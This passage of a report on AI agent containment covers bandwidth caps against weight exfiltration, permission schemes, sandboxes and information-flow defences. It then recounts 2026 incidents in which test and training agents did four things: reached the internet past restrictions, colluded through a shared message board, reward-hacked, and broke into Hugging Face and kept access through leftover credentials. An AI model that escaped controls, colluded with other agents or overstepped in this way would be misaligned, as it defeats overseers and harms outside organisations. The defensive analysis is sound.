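The meaning of a score also depends on whether the model's weights are public. An agent that calls a remote model may be excellent at obtaining computing power and still have no access to the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there are far fewer obstacles to replication. AISI cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. A developer that protects its own weights perfectly therefore delays the spread of its most capable model, but can't prevent somewhat weaker open models from replicating.

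### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weight files are large, which gives defenders an advantage. The minimum time to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte of weights is 8,000 gigabits, so sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps outbound data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 100 days.

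The table applies the same arithmetic to other files, with assumed sizes.

| What leaves | Size | At one gigabit per second | With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer list | 5 megabytes | 0.04 seconds | 0.05% of one day's allowance |
| Agent's instructions and memory | 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 0.5% of one day's allowance |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
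| Larger model's weights | 3 terabytes | 6.7 hours | 300 days |

The cap helps greatly to protect weights but does almost nothing to protect a customer list. A company that uses an office assistant through a remote service has no weights to protect, so it would gain little from the cap and more from restricting where the assistant's tools can send data.

Partial transfers also differ in the harm they do. If the defenders take 30 days to notice, 30 percent of the one-terabyte weight file has left, which isn't a complete working model. But each name leaked from a customer list is already a disclosure. The cap only slows the transfer of weights, which gives the defenders time to stop it if someone is watching for it.

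The developer also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. If a typical reply from the model takes up 4 kilobytes, 10 gigabytes a day is enough for 2.5 million replies. A popular service needs far more than that, and a cap high enough for its replies may also be high enough to let the model's weights out. It can help to set a generous limit for the machines that deliver replies to customers and a very low one for those that store weights.

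A cap should also apply to the whole protected environment. If ten machines can each send 10 gigabytes a day, together they could send out the terabyte in 10 days.

### Outbound limits in practice

Anthropic says in its risk report that it uses "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how quickly data can leave sensitive environments. It says these controls make stealing "multi-terabyte" model weights slower and easier to detect. The description doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't work out whether a transfer would take days or years. Other developers may have similar limits without publicising them.

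The report lists several related controls, some of which would constrain an agent more than others. One rejects requests to operate on sensitive resources if they come from outside approved network locations. This helps against someone using a stolen credential elsewhere, but an agent already working inside an approved location would pass the check. Restrictions that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control are more relevant, because they apply to insiders too.

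Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. This could be a strong barrier to an agent acting alone, if the agent can't give the approval itself and the employee reviews the request carefully. It helps less when the agent already has approved access for its work.

All these limits depend on correct network settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions Claude models that reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Testing the limits can reveal such mistakes. In its April report, Anthropic describes automatic tests of infrastructure changes, which check that two machines can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to. A developer could similarly test a bandwidth cap by sending harmless data out of the protected environment and checking that the transfer slows or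 stops at the limit.

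## How permission schemes decide what an agent may do

An agent's permission scheme is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide which tool calls go ahead. Most permission checks happen after the model requests a call and before the application carries it out. They therefore act earlier than a bandwidth cap, which limits data that is already on its way out.

Suppose a sales manager asks the office assistant to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates. The supplier's email also contains a line asking for the customer list, and the model requests a reply with the list attached. This request may meet five checks:

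1. Does the assistant have an email tool?
2. Do the recipient and the attachment satisfy the company's rules?
3. Does a person or a second model approve?
4. Does the sandbox let the action through?
5. Does the mail service accept the message from this account?

Few deployments need all five checks, and products run them in different orders. The checks use different information, so a request that passes one may still fail another.

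### Is the tool available?

The simplest check is to withhold the tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model cannot request a tool that a rule denies entirely. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only calls that match the rule. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows.

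An allow list permits only the tools on it, while a deny list permits everything except the tools on it. The difference matters most when someone connects a new tool, because an allow list blocks it by default and a deny list lets it run. Claude Code has a mode close to a pure allow list, in which it refuses every call that would otherwise need a person's approval. This mode suits jobs that run with nobody there to approve calls.

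A tool list names the tools but doesn't show how the agent will use them. A sales manager's AI assistant needs email to answer a supplier, so a check on tool names alone can't distinguish that reply from an email that leaks data.

### Do the arguments satisfy a rule?

The arguments are the values the model fills in, such as the recipient and the attachment. Claude Code sorts its rules into deny, ask and allow. According to Anthropic, the software checks them in that order and stops at the first match. If an office assistant worked the same way, a company could deny attachments to outside addresses, ask about other outside email and allow the rest. The deny rule would then block the email with the customer list, even if a broad allow rule also matched it. The answer about delivery dates would go to the manager for approval.

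Developers can add their own code to the sequence. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, this code runs first and can block a call. If it approves the call, the software still checks the deny and ask rules, so a mistake in the developer's code can't override a deny rule.

Company-wide rules have to suit every task, so they are looser than any single task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a policy language for writing narrower ones. Each policy names a tool, permits or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. It also has a priority, in case policies conflict, and a fallback for blocked calls, such as telling the model that the call failed or asking the user. For the sales manager's request, a policy could permit email to the supplier's known address and forbid attachments. Ordinary software checks each call against the policy, so the same call always gets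 the same result.

Progent can use a language model to draft permission policies from the user's request and revise them as the task goes on. The first draft is fairly safe because the model writes it before the agent has read any outside text. Revisions are riskier because by then the model may be working from information influenced by outside text, such as a stranger's email. A cautious design would let the model narrow a policy by itself but require a person's consent to widen it.

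Rules work best on arguments with a fixed form, such as an email address. They work less well on shell commands, which are free text, because there are many ways to write the same action. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's check for commands that delete critical folders can miss some of these commands and doesn't replace an operating-system control. Even when arguments have a fixed form, a rule compares values without any record of where they came from, so the supplier's address looks the same whether the manager typed it or the model copied it from a hostile message.

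### Does a person approve?

A person can judge things that are hard to put in a rule, such as whether a supplier should receive the customer list, but only from what the approval prompt shows. An attentive manager who sees the recipient and the attachment will refuse. If the prompt shows only that the assistant is requesting permission to send an email, the manager can't tell a legitimate reply from a leak. Even a detailed prompt may leave out the text that led the model to make the request.

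The number of approval requests is the other difficulty. In an illustrative snapshot OpenAI published of its own use of Codex, its coding agent, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A second model reviewed the other 720, which would otherwise have interrupted the user. It approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

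A person who agreed with the reviewer would have clicked "yes" 99 times in 100, and it's hard to keep reading prompts carefully at that rate. The snapshot doesn't show whether the reviewer was right, because it includes no count of mistaken approvals. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox.

### Does a second model approve?

Automated approval has quickly become a default. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the starting mode on three of the company's plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Enterprise customers started in Manual mode, which asks a person to approve actions. By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its settings for health data. Runs launched from a script still start in Manual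 mode.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the model usually receives the name of the rule the action broke.

When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code leaves out tool results so that instructions on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans tool results for suspicious content before the main model reads them.

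If the office assistant had such a classifier, it would receive the manager's request to answer a question about delivery dates and then the attempt to send out the customer list, but not the supplier's email. That mismatch might well be enough for it to block the message, because Anthropic's default rules block sensitive details in outgoing messages unless the user's own words authorised them for that recipient. But a classifier that can't read the attachment has to judge it by its name and the conversation. If the list is in a file called "Q3 notes", the classifier may have little evidence that it is confidential.

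The user's words can also block or allow an action. If the user writes "don't push" (don't upload changes), the classifier blocks uploads that the default rules would allow. But it rereads the conversation for every check, so the instruction can be lost when the application shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. To allow a blocked action, the user has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action, which helps prevent a casual remark from becoming a standing permission.

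A permission scheme must also specify what happens when an automated check fails. When the review runs on Anthropic's servers and returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with its other work.

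In Claude Code, the classifier also checks work that one agent delegates to another. It reviews the task before the second agent starts, applies the usual rules to that agent's actions, and reviews its work before the first agent reads the report. If the classifier flags a concern in this last review, the first agent still gets the report, with a warning attached.

Codex uses its reviewer more narrowly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer handles only actions that already need approval, such as using a blocked network connection. Its policy covers exfiltration, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. It refuses critical-risk requests and approves high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough. OpenAI describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays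 the same whoever reviews the action. In June 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default.

### What does the sandbox allow?

The earlier checks examine the wording of a request. A sandbox acts when a program tries to open a file or connect to a server, so it can stop an action that nobody foresaw from the text of the command. But it has no information about the user's purpose, so if the working folder contains a customer list and the sandbox permits connections to the supplier's server, a program can send the list there.

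Codex relies on its sandbox more than Claude Code does. On a user's computer, the operating system by default lets Codex's commands write only to the workspace (the current project folder and some temporary folders) and blocks their network access. Codex has to request approval to go further. In the cloud version, the environment can use the network and any secrets the developer has supplied, such as passwords for downloading software, during setup. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so a hijacked agent can't leak them. The agent then works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access.

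In Claude Code, the sandbox for shell commands is optional, and auto mode doesn't require it. With the sandbox on, commands have no network access by default. The model lists the servers a command needs, and the classifier reviews that list along with the command. If approved, only that command can connect to those servers.

Complete isolation is rarely practical, because programmers constantly download software. OpenAI says that when it runs Codex internally, it allows expected destinations, blocks forbidden ones, and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar one. GitHub puts a firewall around Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent that runs on GitHub's servers. The firewall's default list of permitted hosts includes public sources of software packages.

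A sandbox covers only what runs inside it. GitHub warns that its firewall applies to programs the agent starts through its shell tool, but not to servers connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. It also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall. The firewall works only in GitHub Actions, one of GitHub's hosting environments. In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview of separate cloud sandboxes, which apply a company's existing agent policies. Companies that use both environments should check which network rules apply in each.

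This limit matters a lot for the office assistant. Its email tool probably runs on the mail provider's servers, so cutting off the network in the assistant's code sandbox would not affect the tool.

### What does the receiving service accept?

The mail service makes the final decision. It receives a message and proof of identity, usually a token (a string of characters that stands for a set of permissions). It doesn't receive the manager's request or the supplier's email. If the assistant uses the manager's own login, the service can't detect that an agent sent the message.

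Delegated identity improves on this. The user signs in to the service and agrees to a limited set of permissions, and the service issues a token to the agent's application, which never receives the password. If the token names both the user and the agent, the service can give the agent less access than the user has, record which of them acted, and cancel the agent's access without locking the user out. But the token doesn't indicate whether a particular email is what the user wanted.

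A service that recognises an agent can impose limits that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, as Copilot cloud agent shows. Microsoft's training unit *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that the agent can reach only the repository, or project store, in which it is working. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can upload changes only to its own branches, which keep its work apart from the main version. Someone with write access must approve automated workflows before they run. Where the project requires approval for the agent's changes, the person who requested the work can't give it, so an employee can't use the agent to avoid a colleague's review.

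Identity systems also need to prevent mix-ups between services. Applications get tokens from authorization servers. In its change list for the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project forbids applications from identifying themselves to one authorization server with the credentials they use for another. This helps ensure that the right party holds a token, but that party may still have too many permissions.

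In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle an agent that acts on a person's behalf, how to keep records that tie an agent's actions back to a human, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection. The paper is a request for comments, so it imposes no requirements. That month, NIST also announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agent security and identity.

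NIST's question about least privilege is the hardest of these. Standards for delegated access let a service issue a narrow token, but somebody still has to decide how narrow it should be.

### Tracking untrusted data

The danger in the supplier example is that the same assistant can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A check on one tool call at a time can easily miss it, because reading the email, opening the customer list and answering the supplier are all ordinary actions.

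MITRE's remedy is to restrict tool calls once untrusted text has entered the model's input. The restriction applies to the session as a whole, so it would affect most of an office assistant's work.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, track individual values instead. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

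1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. A quarantined model reads outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches labels to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
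4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a security policy.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the March figures to the address in a colleague's email. The privileged model writes a program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the figures there. If the email also contains a line asking for the customer list, that line can't add a step, because the program is already written and the model that reads the email has no tools. The line could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. To guard against this, the address carries a label recording that it came from an email, and the policy can require confirmation or check that the recipient is already entitled to read the figures.

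If the manager writes "do whatever this email asks", CaMeL's privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. The system also can't stop a hostile document from producing a false summary, because a summary can be wrong without any forbidden tool call. Someone also has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, the user will have to answer frequent prompts again.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) keep closer to the ordinary agent loop. Their planner, FIDES, can therefore adapt more easily during a task than a program written in advance can. It labels data for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning how far the system can trust the data's source. It can store an untrusted tool result in a variable, so that the model passes the result along without reading it. If the model needs to read the result, its context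 takes on the lower level of trust, and the software restricts what the model can do next.

Both designs track where a value came from, which the other checks do not. But they need every tool to pass labels on correctly, including the tool that saves memories.

### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

MCP has its own way of describing risk. A server, which supplies tools, can attach annotations to each one, and the client, which is the application that runs the agent, can use them to decide when to ask the user. The annotations have been part of the standard since March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four:

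| Annotation | What it declares | Assumed if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | No |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside parties | Yes |

A client that follows the standard treats a tool without annotations as dangerous by default. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge that many servers leave the annotations out and that clients vary in how strictly they apply this cautious default.

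All four annotations are hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the standard requires clients to distrust annotations from servers they have no reason to trust. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The maintainers answer that hints can inform decisions, but guarantees have to come from elsewhere, such as network controls or a sandbox.

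Some hints are useful even from a dubious source, because a false warning does less harm than a false reassurance. If a tool is wrongly labelled destructive, the user sees an extra prompt, but a tool wrongly labelled read-only may escape a check altogether. Codex, for example, always prompts for approval when a tool's hints label it destructive, even if they also label it read-only.

The Model Context Protocol has no annotation for marking a tool's effects as lasting. The July 2026 change list includes no changes to the annotations, and the protocol's draft schema still had the same four in November. A tool's author can add a private label, but clients generally won't recognise it. Five proposals for new or related annotations were open in March, but judging by their titles, none was mainly about how long an effect lasts.

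The existing annotations can't fill the gap. A tool that saves memories isn't read-only, but if it only adds entries, its author can truthfully declare it non-destructive. It also counts as closed-world, and the draft schema uses a memory tool as its example of a closed-world tool. Truthful annotations would therefore make the tool look about as mild as any tool that writes can, although a poisoned entry may influence every later session. A tool that schedules a task has the same problem, since adding a task destroys nothing.

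An annotation for lasting effects would pass the maintainers' main test for new proposals, which is whether it would change what a client does. A client could ask for an expiry date, list the change where the user can find it, or refuse to save memories in a session where the agent has read a stranger's text. It would make sense to assume that effects last unless the server declares otherwise, since the other default assumptions are also cautious. But the annotation would achieve little if clients ignored it, and according to the maintainers, no MCP client in March displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

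### Defaults in three coding agents

The table compares documented defaults for Claude Code in interactive sessions, Codex on a user's own computer, and Copilot cloud agent. "None listed" means the vendor's permission and security guides give no separate rule, though the product may have one elsewhere.

| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Copilot cloud agent (August 2026, or undated where marked) |
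|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Automatic, with a prompt at the first read outside the working folders | Automatic | Only the repository it is working in (undated) |
| Writing | Automatic in the working folder; classifier elsewhere | Automatic in the workspace; approval elsewhere | Only to its own branches (undated) |
| Running programs | Automatic for read-only commands; classifier for most others | Automatic inside the sandbox; approval to leave it | Runs on GitHub's servers; workflows wait for a person's approval (undated) |
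| Network access | Classifier reviews it; read-only web requests normally pass | Off; approval to use it | On, through a firewall with a list of permitted hosts |
| Memory | Memory files exempt from the protection for settings | None listed | None listed |
| Schedules | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Agent's own settings | Classifier reviews changes, even if a rule allows them | Read-only in the workspace | Administrators control the firewall; none listed for other settings |

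Codex sets a boundary first and mostly lets the agent act freely inside it. Claude Code relies more on judging each action, and Copilot cloud agent relies more on limiting what GitHub accepts from the agent afterwards. All three could therefore let an unwise edit to a project file through without review, but Copilot's edit would stay on a separate branch until someone merged it.

These are the defaults for a new installation, and users can loosen them considerably. Claude Code and Codex both offer a mode that removes nearly all prompts and checks, which their makers recommend only for isolated environments, if at all. Settings also change quickly, as Claude Code's did between September and November, so the Codex column may already be out of date.

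All three products restrict at least some changes to an agent's settings, but they restrict other lasting changes much less. Claude Code exempts memory files, which is understandable because asking for permission at every save would soon annoy users. But the exemption means that a saved note can affect later sessions without the special review given to a settings change.

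## What the incidents of 2026 showed

Between July and September 2026, AI agents in several tests and training runs took actions that their operators had not wanted, some of them against other organisations' systems. The operators later published accounts of the incidents. It helps to distinguish cases where an agent had wider access than anyone intended, so that no check forbade what it did, from cases where it got past a control that should have stopped it. The two problems need different remedies, and one incident can involve both.

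### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to complete a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

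In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. It also sent harmful files to real people. In ATT&CK's terms, these were attempts at initial access to other people's systems. The agent used prompt injection too, planting instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. A human maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

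CPO Magazine distinguished this case from earlier ones because AISI gives its agents internet access, and AISI's account confirms that the agents never had to leave the sandbox. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI says that no agent tried to break out or attack those systems.

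The exercise relied mostly on written instructions to contain the agents. OpenAI, one of whose models was involved, says the task prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. This was therefore mainly a case of excess access, since a connection meant for downloading software also allowed the agents to message strangers. The agent did get around some network restrictions, but GitHub had set these, not AISI.

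Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

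### From a package service to Hugging Face

OpenAI's case began with ordinary training tasks. In May, its agents worked in sandboxes that often had no internet access but could install software from an internal package service. OpenAI had given the agents a shared account that could both read from and write to this service. One agent that was missing a file left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and added their own. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the service became a message board for agents that should have been working separately. They could post there without exploiting any flaw because the shared account had more access than they needed.

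By the end of May, agents had used the package service to get around OpenAI's restrictions and reach the internet. In June they escalated their privileges by gaining administrator rights over the service. Their activity eventually caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had regained both the board and internet access.

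They were now working on ExploitGym, a difficult test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and some searched for the answers online. They found 14 credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and used these and several previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of servers, in less than 13 hours. The intrusion involved credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. Agents also broke out of their sandbox, an example of Escape to Host.

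Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The two companies had been investigating the same event, Hugging Face as the target and OpenAI as the operator of the agents, which makes the core of the story hard to doubt.

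OpenAI attributes the behaviour largely to reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer and kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

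This is overreach, but the message board makes the behaviour harder to classify. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group, while others declined to take part. One agent paused because it judged that running code on Hugging Face was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

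People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. A team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 an alert led responders to the right evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary.

The tests ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. It also found that adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results support using a second model to review risky calls, though OpenAI was testing its own products on an attack it had already studied.

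### A misconfigured test environment

Out-Law reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted, days before AISI's disclosure, that their models were behind cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic described a misconfigured outside test environment that let Claude models reach the internet. This was a case of excess access, but the connection was open by mistake, whereas AISI knew its connection was open and misjudged what agents would do with it. A developer can depend on settings it doesn't control, so someone should try to reach the internet from inside the environment before a run starts.

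### The September pause and the controls that followed

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August, while OpenAI hardened its research environments and attacked them itself to look for weaknesses. Despite this work, another of the company's research models reached the internet on September 20.

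During training on a search task, an OpenAI model that should have seen only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed.

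The boundary in place was incomplete. The incident most resembles exfiltration, because anything an agent types into an outside chatbot leaves the company, whether or not it is confidential. The consequences seem to have been far smaller than in July, but OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI's new controls came in stages:

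- On September 28, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration.
- In October it took frontier training off the live internet. Models now use a stored version of the web, as Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports.
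- In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

As part of the October change, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups what they found under three headings: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. These are much the same failures as in July. It is better for a company to find them itself, but the results suggest that the next boundary will have gaps too.

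The November controls include a way to halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Training also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop probably matters more, because most of the delay in the July incidents came before anyone gave an order. OpenAI acted on an alert that came 11 days after the agents regained internet access. At AISI, the behaviour began on July 25 and an alert came on July 28, after which staff ended every run within an hour. The automatic stop still depends on monitoring noticing the connection, which is one of the assumptions OpenAI had made before September.

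### What each kind of failure requires

The table separates the message board from the intrusion that followed, because they failed in different ways.

| Case | Intended limit | What failed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber range | Agents work only on the simulated networks | Open internet connection, with the limits in a prompt | Excess access |
| Claude in an outside company's test | No internet | Misconfigured environment | Excess access |
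| OpenAI's message board | Agents work separately | Shared account that could write to a common service | Excess access |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No internet, and Hugging Face's own protections | Flaws in software on both sides, helped by exposed credentials | Crossed boundary |
| OpenAI's September training run | Stored copy of the web only | Gap in network restrictions | Crossed boundary |

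Better enforcement achieves little where access is too wide, because no suitable rule exists to enforce. Somebody has to notice what the access permits and write a rule to limit it. For example, an agent that installs packages rarely needs write access to the repository they come from, and separate accounts make it easier to keep one run's files away from another's. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

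Permissions can also become too wide as models improve, even if the permissions themselves stay the same. AISI says that the risk of open internet access had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. This is a reason to review an agent's permissions whenever a company upgrades the model behind it, even if its tools and tasks haven't changed. After an upgrade, an office assistant may be able to get from a shared folder to the payroll system when it couldn't before.

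A crossed boundary is a different problem. The rules already barred OpenAI's agents from the internet, and stricter wording would not have kept them off it. The boundary has to hold even when one part of it fails. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk code, at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster. If each layer had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail together 1 time in 100. If a single flaw could open both, the chance would still be 1 in 10. The package service was this kind of weakness, because the sandbox could reach it and it could reach the internet.

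Narrow permissions still help after a boundary fails, because they limit what the agent can do with the access it gains. The exposed Hugging Face credentials gave write access to the platform. If they had been short-lived or read-only, the agents could have done less with them.

The two kinds of failure also compound each other. When an agent found a flaw, the message board made it possible for agents in other runs to pick up the method and the credentials, which would otherwise have stayed within the first agent's run. Removing the excess access would have made each flaw less useful, though it would not have fixed the flaws themselves.

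The "GO" message points to a gap in approval that neither sort of fix covers. If approval is just text in the model's input, any agent that can add text to that input can appear to grant it. A permission scheme therefore has to ensure that approval comes from someone entitled to give it, through a channel that other agents can't write to.

### How representative the cases are

Four disclosures are a small sample, and all concern tests or training rather than ordinary use. Both AISI and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure how well models could attack. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the agents that used the most reasoning were the most likely to join the message board. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

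Some of the incidents, though, occurred outside tests of offensive skill. In OpenAI's earliest example, on May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the online files the spreadsheet referred to, so it tried to break through the package service to get them. The September model was working on a search task. The incidents involved unsolvable tasks more consistently than hacking tasks, and an office assistant will meet many unsolvable tasks, for example when a link has expired or it can't open a folder.

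The organisations involved also wrote most of the evidence, and they may have left things out. The headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) mentions things that OpenAI "still hasn't disclosed". Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but that is hard to believe of the July intrusion, which Hugging Face discovered independently, or of AISI's case, in which GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

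Outside scrutiny has been useful but limited. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they concentrated on July 7 to 13 and gave much less attention to the weeks when OpenAI's staff missed the early signs.

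These incidents do not establish a rate for agents in general. Organisations with weaker monitoring may have missed similar incidents, and others may have detected them but not disclosed them.

### Persistence without self-exfiltration

Several of these agents achieved persistence, at least for days or weeks. OpenAI's first message board lasted from May 12 until the rebuild in early July, and agents in one run could use what agents in another had left there. Administrator accounts that agents created on June 26 still existed when OpenAI took the service offline on July 5. On July 9 agents obtained access tokens valid for a year, although OpenAI later removed the service from that environment. At AISI, later agents took over an earlier agent's accounts and files until the institute and GitHub removed them.

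In the clearest example, on July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. No program had to keep running in between, so stopping the agents would not have removed the key material. Responders also had to find what the agents had stored and revoke every credential it could produce.

All of this persistence came from a package service and ordinary accounts, not from a memory feature or a scheduler, so a review based on tool names would have missed it.

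Training may also have preserved the tendency to look for a shared place to leave messages. The model behind most of the July activity had trained while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Wiping the board removed the messages but not the learned tendency. This isn't persistence in MITRE's sense, but it may help explain why the board was back within days. OpenAI eventually shut down the whole family of models and locked away their weights.

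No published account of these incidents describes an agent moving model weights out of its developer's control. Agents did take datasets, credentials and source code, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. But no one was testing for self-exfiltration, as they would in a replication evaluation. The agents were trying to get answers to test questions, and a copy of their own weights would not have provided any. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if copying itself were a way to finish the task.

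## How much of each tactic permissions cover

Several agents in the 2026 incidents kept their influence by leaving notes, accounts and keys where later agents could find them. Permission schemes mostly judge one tool call at a time, so they may be worse at handling these lasting changes than at handling a suspicious email. The links between mitigations and techniques in ATLAS are a good place to start testing this.

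### What MITRE links to permissions

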